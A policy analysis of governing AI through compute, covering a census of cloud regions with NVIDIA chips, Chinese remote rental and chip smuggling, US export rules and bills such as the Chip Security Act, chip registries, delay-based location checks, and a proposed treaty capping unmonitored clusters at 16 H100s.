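To find out which governments could regulate AI through compute, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of public cloud regions. A cloud region is a group of connected data centers in one area, which a customer chooses when renting machines. In October 2023, they listed every region run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, using the companies' websites and customer interfaces, and recorded which of five NVIDIA chips each region offered. They also interviewed ten experts.

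The census found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips. The table separates the A100 and the H100, the chips then most useful for training.

| Location | Regions with any of the chips | Regions with A100s | Regions with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China, excluding Hong Kong | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| European Union | 11 | 8 | 1 |
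| Rest of the world | 41 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 48 | 9 |

Besides the United States and China, 15 places had A100s or H100s: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call this group the "Compute North" and argue that its governments could check models during training. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only the older V100, which was better suited to running finished models. Everywhere else was a "Compute Desert", with no public cloud AI compute.

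The census counted regions, not chips, so a region with a few hundred H100s counted the same as one with 20,000. The cloud companies keep the number of chips confidential, and none of the experts would give figures, though they generally agreed that American regions had more chips. The census also left out Google's own chips and private clusters such as Meta's.

Newer data confirm the American lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15%. The three largest sites that Epoch AI listed in November 2026 are all American.

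The rest of the map has changed more. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions and none of the listed chips, but in 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. Malaysia had one region in 2023, with V100s. By November 2026, the American government required a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia because it was worried about chips passing through the country. It also required licences for exports to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which were also in the Compute South, and to Singapore.

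### Training in a country without the rules

Few countries impose duties on cluster operators, so there is little evidence of how many developers would move to avoid them. Norway, a partial exception, requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. Heim and colleagues take this risk seriously and think their scheme depends on other countries adopting it too.

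Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers outside the United States could usually send their training jobs to American cloud regions with little loss of performance. An American developer could just as easily train a model abroad and bring the finished weights home. Inference often needs to be closer to users, because a voice assistant, for example, responds too slowly if the computer is far away.

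If the rules are light, cost should discourage developers from moving abroad. If foreign compute cost 10% more, moving a $140 million training run would add $14 million, far more than it costs a developer to identify itself to a cloud company and answer some questions. But developers might move if a rule could delay or forbid the run. A company that spends billions of dollars on compute every quarter might pay a lot to avoid a delay of several months.

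Electricity limits the largest developers more than others. Few places could quickly supply another site the size of New Carlisle. But a cluster of Rubin chips that can do 10^26 operations in a month needs at most about 63 megawatts. Japan's planned Noetra cluster would be large enough, and many other countries could power one like it. So a power shortage may keep the leading companies' main operations where they are but not stop someone from moving abroad a single training run that SB 1047 would have covered.

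The scarcity of chips is a stronger limit, because the United States can refuse to supply them. A country that wanted to attract developers with lax rules would still need NVIDIA's chips or a good substitute, and Huawei's production is still far behind. The United States could therefore use export licences to impose conditions on foreign operators, if it chose to.

A developer that trains abroad doesn't necessarily escape the rules for developers. If it sells the model in Europe, the EU's AI Act still applies, and the developer has to document how much compute it used. But the regulator may have no records from the cluster's operator to check that figure against. If the developer uses the model only inside the company, European regulators may not hear about it.

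### Renting chips across a border

Chinese companies provide the best evidence on remote access because American export controls stop them from buying NVIDIA's best chips. Until November 2026, those controls didn't generally stop them from renting the same chips abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, the Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

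*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. It also cites an estimate of about 1 million by analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. That amount would increase the compute available to China by at least 80%.

Most of this compute is outside the United States. About 13% is in American data centers, according to a report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft cited in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). The report attributes most of that share to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. It estimates that ByteDance will be renting about 60,000 of NVIDIA's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000. A Blackwell chip is a little more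 than twice as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so 60,000 of them are equivalent to about 140,000 H100s. If that is most of the 13%, the total is somewhat over 1 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's estimate.

ByteDance may use some of its rented chips for work unrelated to developing advanced models. The company still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, and recommending videos takes a lot of compute.

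NVIDIA's co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. A developer does get the same trained model either way, but the difference matters a great deal to a government, because an operator can cut off a customer and nobody can easily take back a chip. Rogelberg also cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because American intelligence agencies can collect more information inside the United States. If so, one argument for letting them rent from American data centers, with identity checks, is that the government can watch what they do there, although they could still train powerful models while being watched.

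### Smuggled chips

Operator rules are hardest to apply to smuggled chips, because their owners have a strong reason to hide them. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s in one place, they would exceed SB 1047's cluster threshold even in 16-bit arithmetic, but they are more likely to be spread among many owners.

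Prosecutors have since brought several cases. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, a small part of CNAS's median estimate for one year. A much larger investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Rogelberg reports suspicions, which no court has confirmed, that it diverted at least $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips, which could be more than 200,000 chips at the same price.

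It isn't clear who runs the smuggled chips. The census found no H100s in the Chinese regions of the six big cloud companies, and one of the experts thought that any smuggled chips were probably in private clusters, since a large cloud company would risk its business with NVIDIA by offering them openly. But SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reported that a meaningful number of H100s were available on various Chinese clouds and marketplaces. Smaller providers, which have less to lose, could be the ones offering them.

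China also gets components for its own chips illegally. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits) in violation of American controls.

Legal sales could exceed smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls at the Commerce Department, used to presume that it would refuse licences to sell H200s to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Chinese buyers are supposed to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Sales of each type of chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers have bought. CNAS (2026) estimated that Americans had bought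 about 1.7 million H200s, so China could buy up to about 850,000.

| How Chinese companies get advanced American chips | Estimated scale | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Renting them remotely | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, probably near the low end | Cloud companies don't publish who their customers are |
| Smuggling | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 | Smugglers hide their sales |
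| Buying H200s legally | Up to 850,000 chips | This is a limit, not a count of actual sales |

Renting is probably the most important way around the controls, and operators are well placed to detect it. They can do little about smuggling, because the operator of a smuggled chip is usually part of the violation.

### From the Diffusion Rule to a remote access rule

The Biden administration's last major attempt to control where large clusters are built was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes faced the strictest. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each could import chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, or about 50,000 high-end chips, according to the law firm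 Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country could double this quota by making certain commitments to the United States.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, because it runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. TPP also leaves out sparsity, so it avoids most of the ambiguity in SB 1047's cluster threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, one cluster at that threshold would have used up about the whole quota of a middle-tier country. The quota would have made it very difficult for a developer to move a large operation to such a country, whatever its rules.

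Technology companies and some American allies objected strongly, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, in the document that introduced new limits on remote access. BIS (2026) said these limits were meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by using data centers in third countries.

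Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, a supplier has needed a licence since 19 November to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that gives significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Eighty-six Rubin chips, a little over one rack, would exceed it. The threshold is 67 to 133 times lower than SB 1047's, depending on whether one reads SB 1047 as referring to 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

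The rule also covers chips that change use after delivery. An operator that already serves such customers has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to any company that expects to need NVIDIA's next chip. The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers" that work as a unit, without specifying a link speed. This suits distributed training better than SB 1047's 100-gigabit test, but leaves unclear when two sites count as linked.

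In practice, the rule makes foreign operators find out who ultimately owns their large customers. It comes closer to SB 1047's customer checks than anything in the recent laws for developers. But it still has large gaps, because it doesn't cover American data centers and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An operator may therefore have to work out whether a customer is running a recommendation system or training a model.

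For developers in general, the rule's most important limit is that it depends on a customer's nationality and not on what the customer trains. It would not cover a British or American developer that moved a dangerous training run to Malaysia to avoid scrutiny at home.

### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to cover remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill will expire unless the Senate also passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. BIS based its November rule on its existing power to control transfers of chips. A clear power over remote access would let BIS close the gap for American data centers, and would be harder for a later administration to undo.

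The *Cloud Security Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is much narrower. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in June. Cloud companies could voluntarily tell the Commerce Department if they suspected customers linked to American adversaries of misusing their services, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. That would ease the conflict with the Stored Communications Act that the department's 2024 proposal ran into. The House bill faces the same January deadline.

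Voluntary reporting is very different from a know-your-customer duty. Suppose a shell company asks to rent 5,000 chips. Under a know-your-customer duty, the cloud company must find out who owns the shell company before providing the service, and it can be penalized if it doesn't. Under the Cloud Security Act, it could rent out the chips without asking. If an employee later became suspicious, the company could report the customer, but it might lose valuable business by doing so, and it could legally stay silent. A company that doesn't ask who owns its customers will also have fewer suspicions to report.

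In the same press release, Moolenaar describes the bill as if it required cloud companies to verify users' identities, which doesn't match the release's own description of voluntary reporting. The bill would still be useful because it would protect companies that want to report. It would work best alongside a duty to check customers, so that operators would have the information and be allowed to share it.

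### Would common rules keep developers from leaving?

An agreement among a few governments could cover most of the compute outside China. In the 2023 census, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and South Korea had all nine regions with H100s and 34 of the 48 with A100s. China and Hong Kong had ten of the other 14 regions with A100s. New sites in the Gulf and Southeast Asia have made that list less complete, but many of them belong to American companies or depend on American chips.

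Common rules would also help with compute structuring, since a developer could split its work between a provider in Virginia and another in Frankfurt. To detect this, governments would have to share large customers' compute totals with each other. Heim and colleagues warn that the United States and China would both have strong incentives to misuse any access this gave them, because the information is commercially and strategically valuable. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to help its intelligence agencies, and European governments may have similar concerns about the US CLOUD Act. A sensible compromise would be for each country to keep detailed records at home and share only verified customer names and chip-hours above a high threshold.

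The main objection to strict rules, that they would send customers to foreign providers, is much weaker against a rule for only the largest AI customers. Critics raised it against the plan to identify every foreign customer of American cloud companies. Someone who rents ten servers can switch to Alibaba or a European company in an afternoon, and may well do so to avoid sending a passport scan. But a developer that needs 25,000 of the newest chips has few alternatives, and most of them are American.

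Even so, governments that resent American conditions have an incentive to support other suppliers. The November rule partly protects American companies from losing business by letting exporters ship chips to them in the five newly restricted countries without a licence, provided the exporters file monthly reports. Local companies in Malaysia or Brazil don't get that exemption, and some may turn to Huawei if its chips improve. The United States would then lose its influence over those operators.

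China is the largest gap in any agreement among American allies, though it is tightening its own controls for different reasons. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving computing clusters. The draft would cover Chinese companies that deploy restricted models overseas, which could make it harder for them to run those models on rented foreign machines. It would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface.

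Export controls provide no oversight of training inside China. Only the Chinese government can require operators there to identify their customers and keep records, and other governments would need a way to check that it was enforcing those rules before relying on them.

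## What would registering chips and small clusters add, and at what cost?

A chip registry would cover much of what duties on large operators miss, such as chips that a developer owns and doesn't declare. Governments could start one fairly soon, and Congress is close to requiring security checks on exported AI chips. The strictest proposals would put any cluster bigger than two ordinary AI servers under inspection. That would affect universities and small companies and give a lot of power to whoever runs the system.

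### Following a chip from the factory

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that current rules focus on how people use AI and leave the hardware largely unregulated. They want governments to track chips all the way from production to the organisations that use them. Operator duties start later, once someone has built a cluster and disclosed it.

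A registry would give the regulator a total to check operators' reports against. Ansari compares this to nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors track declared material as it moves between facilities. If manufacturers have delivered a million chips of one model and operators have declared 950,000, the regulator knows that 50,000 are missing and who last reported having them.

Each chip would need an identity that is hard to copy. The H100's built-in signing key could provide one. The manufacturer would enter each chip in the registry, and later owners would record every sale or move. Before removing a chip from the registry, owners would have to prove that they had destroyed it. Otherwise, they could report working chips as scrap and sell them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with unique IDs and a registry, then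 adding random audits, and only later adding special features to the chips.

The beginning of this chain is easy to watch because few companies are involved. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes has between six and 59. Many more companies are involved later in the chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's chips pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, a few large distributors, and many small resellers around the world.

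Barnett therefore considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. A government could order owners to declare their existing chips and compare the declarations with sales records, but people with smuggled chips would be unlikely to declare them. Older chips become a smaller share of the world's compute as faster ones appear. This only partly helps, because whether someone can carry out a secret training run depends on how many untracked chips they have, not on those chips' share of the total.

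Paper records are also easy to falsify. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already left, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of checking export documents as low, and that of random return requests as much higher. These requests require the holder to send back particular chips at short notice, which is difficult if the chips are in another country.

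### How can a signal show where a chip is?

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, so the time sets a limit on the distance. For a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds:

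Maximum distance = 300,000 km per second x 0.010 seconds / 2 = 1,500 km

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point. The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 km, since light travels about a third slower in fibre-optic cable and the chip needs time to compute its answer.

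Someone could make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but to make it look nearer they would have to extract its secret key and copy it to a machine near the landmark. A relay beside the landmark wouldn't be enough, because it would still have to wait for the real chip to sign the number. The check therefore depends on how well the key is protected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a regulator can narrow down a chip's location by combining measurements from several landmarks.

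Every millisecond of delay in a chip's reply adds 150 km to its maximum distance from the landmark. This is precise enough to show that a chip is in Texas rather than Shenzhen. Telling Shenzhen from neighboring Hong Kong would take a landmark very close to the chip and an almost instant reply. Ordinary checks also can't show whether 100 chips are in one room or in ten nearby buildings, so they are much better suited to export controls than to a limit on cluster size.

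Checking chips' locations by measuring communication delays is cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce the method within about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years. The measurement also reveals little about the customer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the chip measures the delay itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

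A chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or disconnected from the internet can't respond to a location check. Barnett would require new chips to confirm their location before they can work. That would deal with chips that don't respond, but a network failure or a mistake by the regulator could then stop a legitimate business's computers. A milder rule would treat a missing response as a reason to send an inspector.

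### What exists and what is still on paper

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and sorted them by how close each is to being usable. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, electricity metering, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by signal delay, identity checks on customers |
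| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, proof of how someone trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only when several governments approve, chips that refuse fast links outside an approved group |

A registry with location checks could show governments roughly where chips are. To learn what the chips are doing, governments would have to rely on operators' records and inspections, or wait for better chips. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed.

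One proposed off-switch would put 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip. Each circuit would disable part of the chip unless the circuit regularly received a valid licence. The circuits would have no more than 40,000 transistors each, so together they would use at most about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. In another design, a chip whose licence had expired would run at 1% of its normal speed. The time needed to replace the world's chips is a bigger problem than the space the circuits would take up. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms of this kind, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

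That means late 2031 at the earliest, counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared. By then, even a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would have cut the computation needed to match a training run of 10^26 operations to about 2.4 x 10^23, half of what Covenant-72B used. New chips could arrive too late to control the abilities that worry governments today, though they might still help control more advanced ones.

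Ansari thinks the hardware can be breakable, as long as breaking it would cost an ordinary company more than obeying the rules. A government with a specialist laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so thousands of times would be impractical and would leave traces for inspectors to find. A hidden weakness added during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

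### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to congress.wiki. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, says the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42-0 on 26 March 2026.

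The committee's version is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main terms. Within a year, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Commerce would also have a year to write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm whether a chip has been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering.

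The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows mechanisms other than a location signal. It lists periodic audits, location checks through a landmark server, and certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their own chips, and Commerce could approve other methods. A company such as Microsoft might only need to certify that its chips in Malaysia are accounted for. That is reasonable for a company with a lot to lose, but the government would again be relying on the operator's word.

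Rehman, who wants an international treaty to pause AI development, objects that "periodic" inspections give owners time to move or replace chips. The Super Micro case suggests this is a real risk. Rehman also notes that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the act passes. The bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. That record would be the beginning of a registry, but it would leave out every chip that stays in the United States, where most of the largest clusters are.

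The chip industry opposed the bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this.

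The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could make chips easier to attack. The risk is more serious for a remote off-switch than for a signed reply to a server, because an attacker who took over the switch could shut down a customer's whole cluster. Supporters also see a benefit for exporters. An amendment filed with the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2025 suggests that better detection of smuggling could let the government approve larger shipments to more countries.

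Semafor reported in August 2026 that the White House opposed the Chip Security Act and two related chip bills, while several conservative groups wanted all three in the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the bills needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill five days later. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the bill's contents.

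Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on 8 December that the House could vote on the defense bill that week. The bill will probably become law in some form, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. They quote a former White House official, Chris McGuire, who expects the bill to make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Operators would then face tighter rules on their customers just as exporters began tracking their chips.

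### A treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The Chip Security Act aims to stop smuggling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop the development of AI that is much smarter than people at everything. Its four authors, including Barnett, all work at MIRI. They think such an AI could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to control it. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that banned training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

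The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. This is stricter than registration, because the owner of a larger cluster would have to move it or accept monitoring. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until better monitoring hardware was available. People could keep using existing models.

Under the cluster limit, a single unmonitored cluster could do a training run that needed approval, but would take far too long to do a banned one. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s do about 6.3 x 10^15 operations a second. They would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in 18 days and the ban threshold of 10^24 in five years.

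Several such clusters working together are harder to rule out. A cluster of sixteen H100s has 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to train a model the size of Covenant-72B. If communication didn't slow them down, 20 of these clusters could match that model's total compute in about six weeks. The total would still be below the ban's threshold, but monitors might not detect the training.

The table compares the treaty's limit with two other thresholds. The prices are based on Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, and the power figures exclude cooling.

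| Rule | H100s needed to reach it | Power drawn by the chips | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's cluster threshold, in 16-bit arithmetic | 101,000 | 70 megawatts | $3.2 billion |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | 760 | 0.5 megawatts | $24 million |
| Scher and colleagues' limit | 16 | 11 kilowatts | $0.5 million |

The largest cluster in the table requires a major grid connection, while 16 H100s, at up to about 700 watts each, need about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. The small cluster could fit in an office, and an electricity company would have no reason to notice it. With Rubin chips it would be smaller still, because two of them exceed the limit in 8-bit arithmetic.

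Outside observation can therefore help find clusters like those in SB 1047, but not clusters of 16 or 20 chips. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence work. Sales records matter most for small clusters, since an inspector can at least use them to work out where to look. The best argument for starting a registry before anyone needs it is that a government can't easily reconstruct years of sales afterwards.

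### Should governments prepare before they decide?

Barnett argues that governments should act now even if they don't agree that AI development should stop, because if they later decide it should, stopping it may be impossible. By then, chips could have spread to too many owners, or efficient training methods could have made small clusters enough to train a dangerous model. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy.

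Nobody knows when any of these changes would become irreversible, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments would look for existing stocks of chips, require location checks on new ones and keep manufacturing concentrated. They would also fund research on monitoring and begin sharing information with rivals. Barnett argues that the same preparations would help a government that wanted only to slow AI development or steer it in a safer direction.

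This argument is persuasive for measures that are cheap and easy to undo. If a registry of new AI chips turned out to be unnecessary, manufacturers and governments would have wasted some money on record keeping. But Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from the cloud instead. That would burden those buyers immediately, whether or not a pause ever came. It would also send more business to the five companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

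Uncertainty about the point of no return could be used to support almost any restriction, since a harsher one always preserves more options. To decide how much to spend on avoiding that point, a government would still have to judge how likely a disaster is and how much each measure would reduce the risk. Barnett also notes that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to governments that accept less assurance, such as those that rely mainly on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports.

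### Who would a low threshold affect?

A university department or a small company can afford 16 H100s. The treaty's training thresholds would affect even more people. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^22 operations cost around $14,000, so a researcher with a modest grant could need an international body's approval to train a model. The ban would begin at 10^24 operations, which cost about $1.4 million. Training the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 x 10^24 operations, four times that limit.

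Scher and colleagues reply that most people would keep the AI services they already use and that the thresholds are open to negotiation. They prefer to start with low thresholds because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Researchers could also use chips in monitored facilities. This works well for a student who only needs a faster computer, but it is less convincing for a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own machines or a company that fears inspectors will leak its designs. Scher and colleagues themselves list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of useful AI among the treaty's costs.

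Inspection also becomes more intrusive as clusters get smaller. A regulator can ask Amazon about a customer at New Carlisle, but a company with 20 chips in its own office has no separate operator, so the inspector has to ask the company itself or visit it. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS already struggles to enforce export controls with its budget and technology, and they would reserve site visits for the riskiest exports. They suggest cheaper video inspections, but warn that cheats could use AI to fake the video.

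Advocates hope that checks built into chips will eventually make many inspections unnecessary. Location checks can already do part of this with little loss of privacy. The treaty would need proof that an unmonitored cluster is small and that its owner isn't training a banned model, but no comparable check can provide that today. Until the hardware exists, a low threshold means either more inspections or many unnoticed violations.

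### Who would control the registry?

Sastry and colleagues discuss chip registries as one way to gain visibility, but warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse them. A list of AI chips and their owners would help a government find a dissident group's computers or favour well-connected companies. Governments may also fear spying and refuse to register the chips in their military data centres, and Barnett recognises that rivals would then have trouble trusting the totals.

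A remote off-switch would concentrate far more power than a registry. A country that bought such chips would depend on whoever issued the licences, and Ansari expects many governments to reject that dependence. Some advocates would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip. That would be much safer than letting the US government decide alone, but Ansari finds no detailed design for such a system. Governments could avoid most of the problem by keeping a registry without an off-switch, although they would then have to seize illegal chips physically.

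Scher and colleagues' own arrangement doesn't spread power very widely. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, and Scher and colleagues want to keep the number of decision-makers small so that the council can adapt quickly. They admit that this creates some risk of authoritarian control, but they think the risk is smaller than on the current path. Someone who shares their fears about superintelligence might still want stronger protection for the countries outside the council.

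Very strict export controls could also push a rival country to develop its own chips faster, according to a game-theory model that Ansari cites. If that happened, fewer new chips would come from factories the registry covered.

### Limits on research

A treaty that controlled only chips would weaken every year as training became more efficient. Barnett therefore expects governments to need some restrictions on AI research to restrain development for more than a few months. The restrictions would cover distributed training and work that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that could help people defeat the treaty's monitoring.

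They describe these limits as narrow, but the boundary would be hard to draw. A method that makes training cheaper could help someone build a superintelligence or help a university train a better weather model. Americans could also use the First Amendment to challenge a ban on publishing such work. Barnett suggests interviewing leading researchers regularly to check what they are working on, which might be practical because fairly few people can advance the most capable models. Governments would still be watching scientists who had done nothing wrong, and Barnett offers no convincing way to check secret military programmes. Barnett acknowledges that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.
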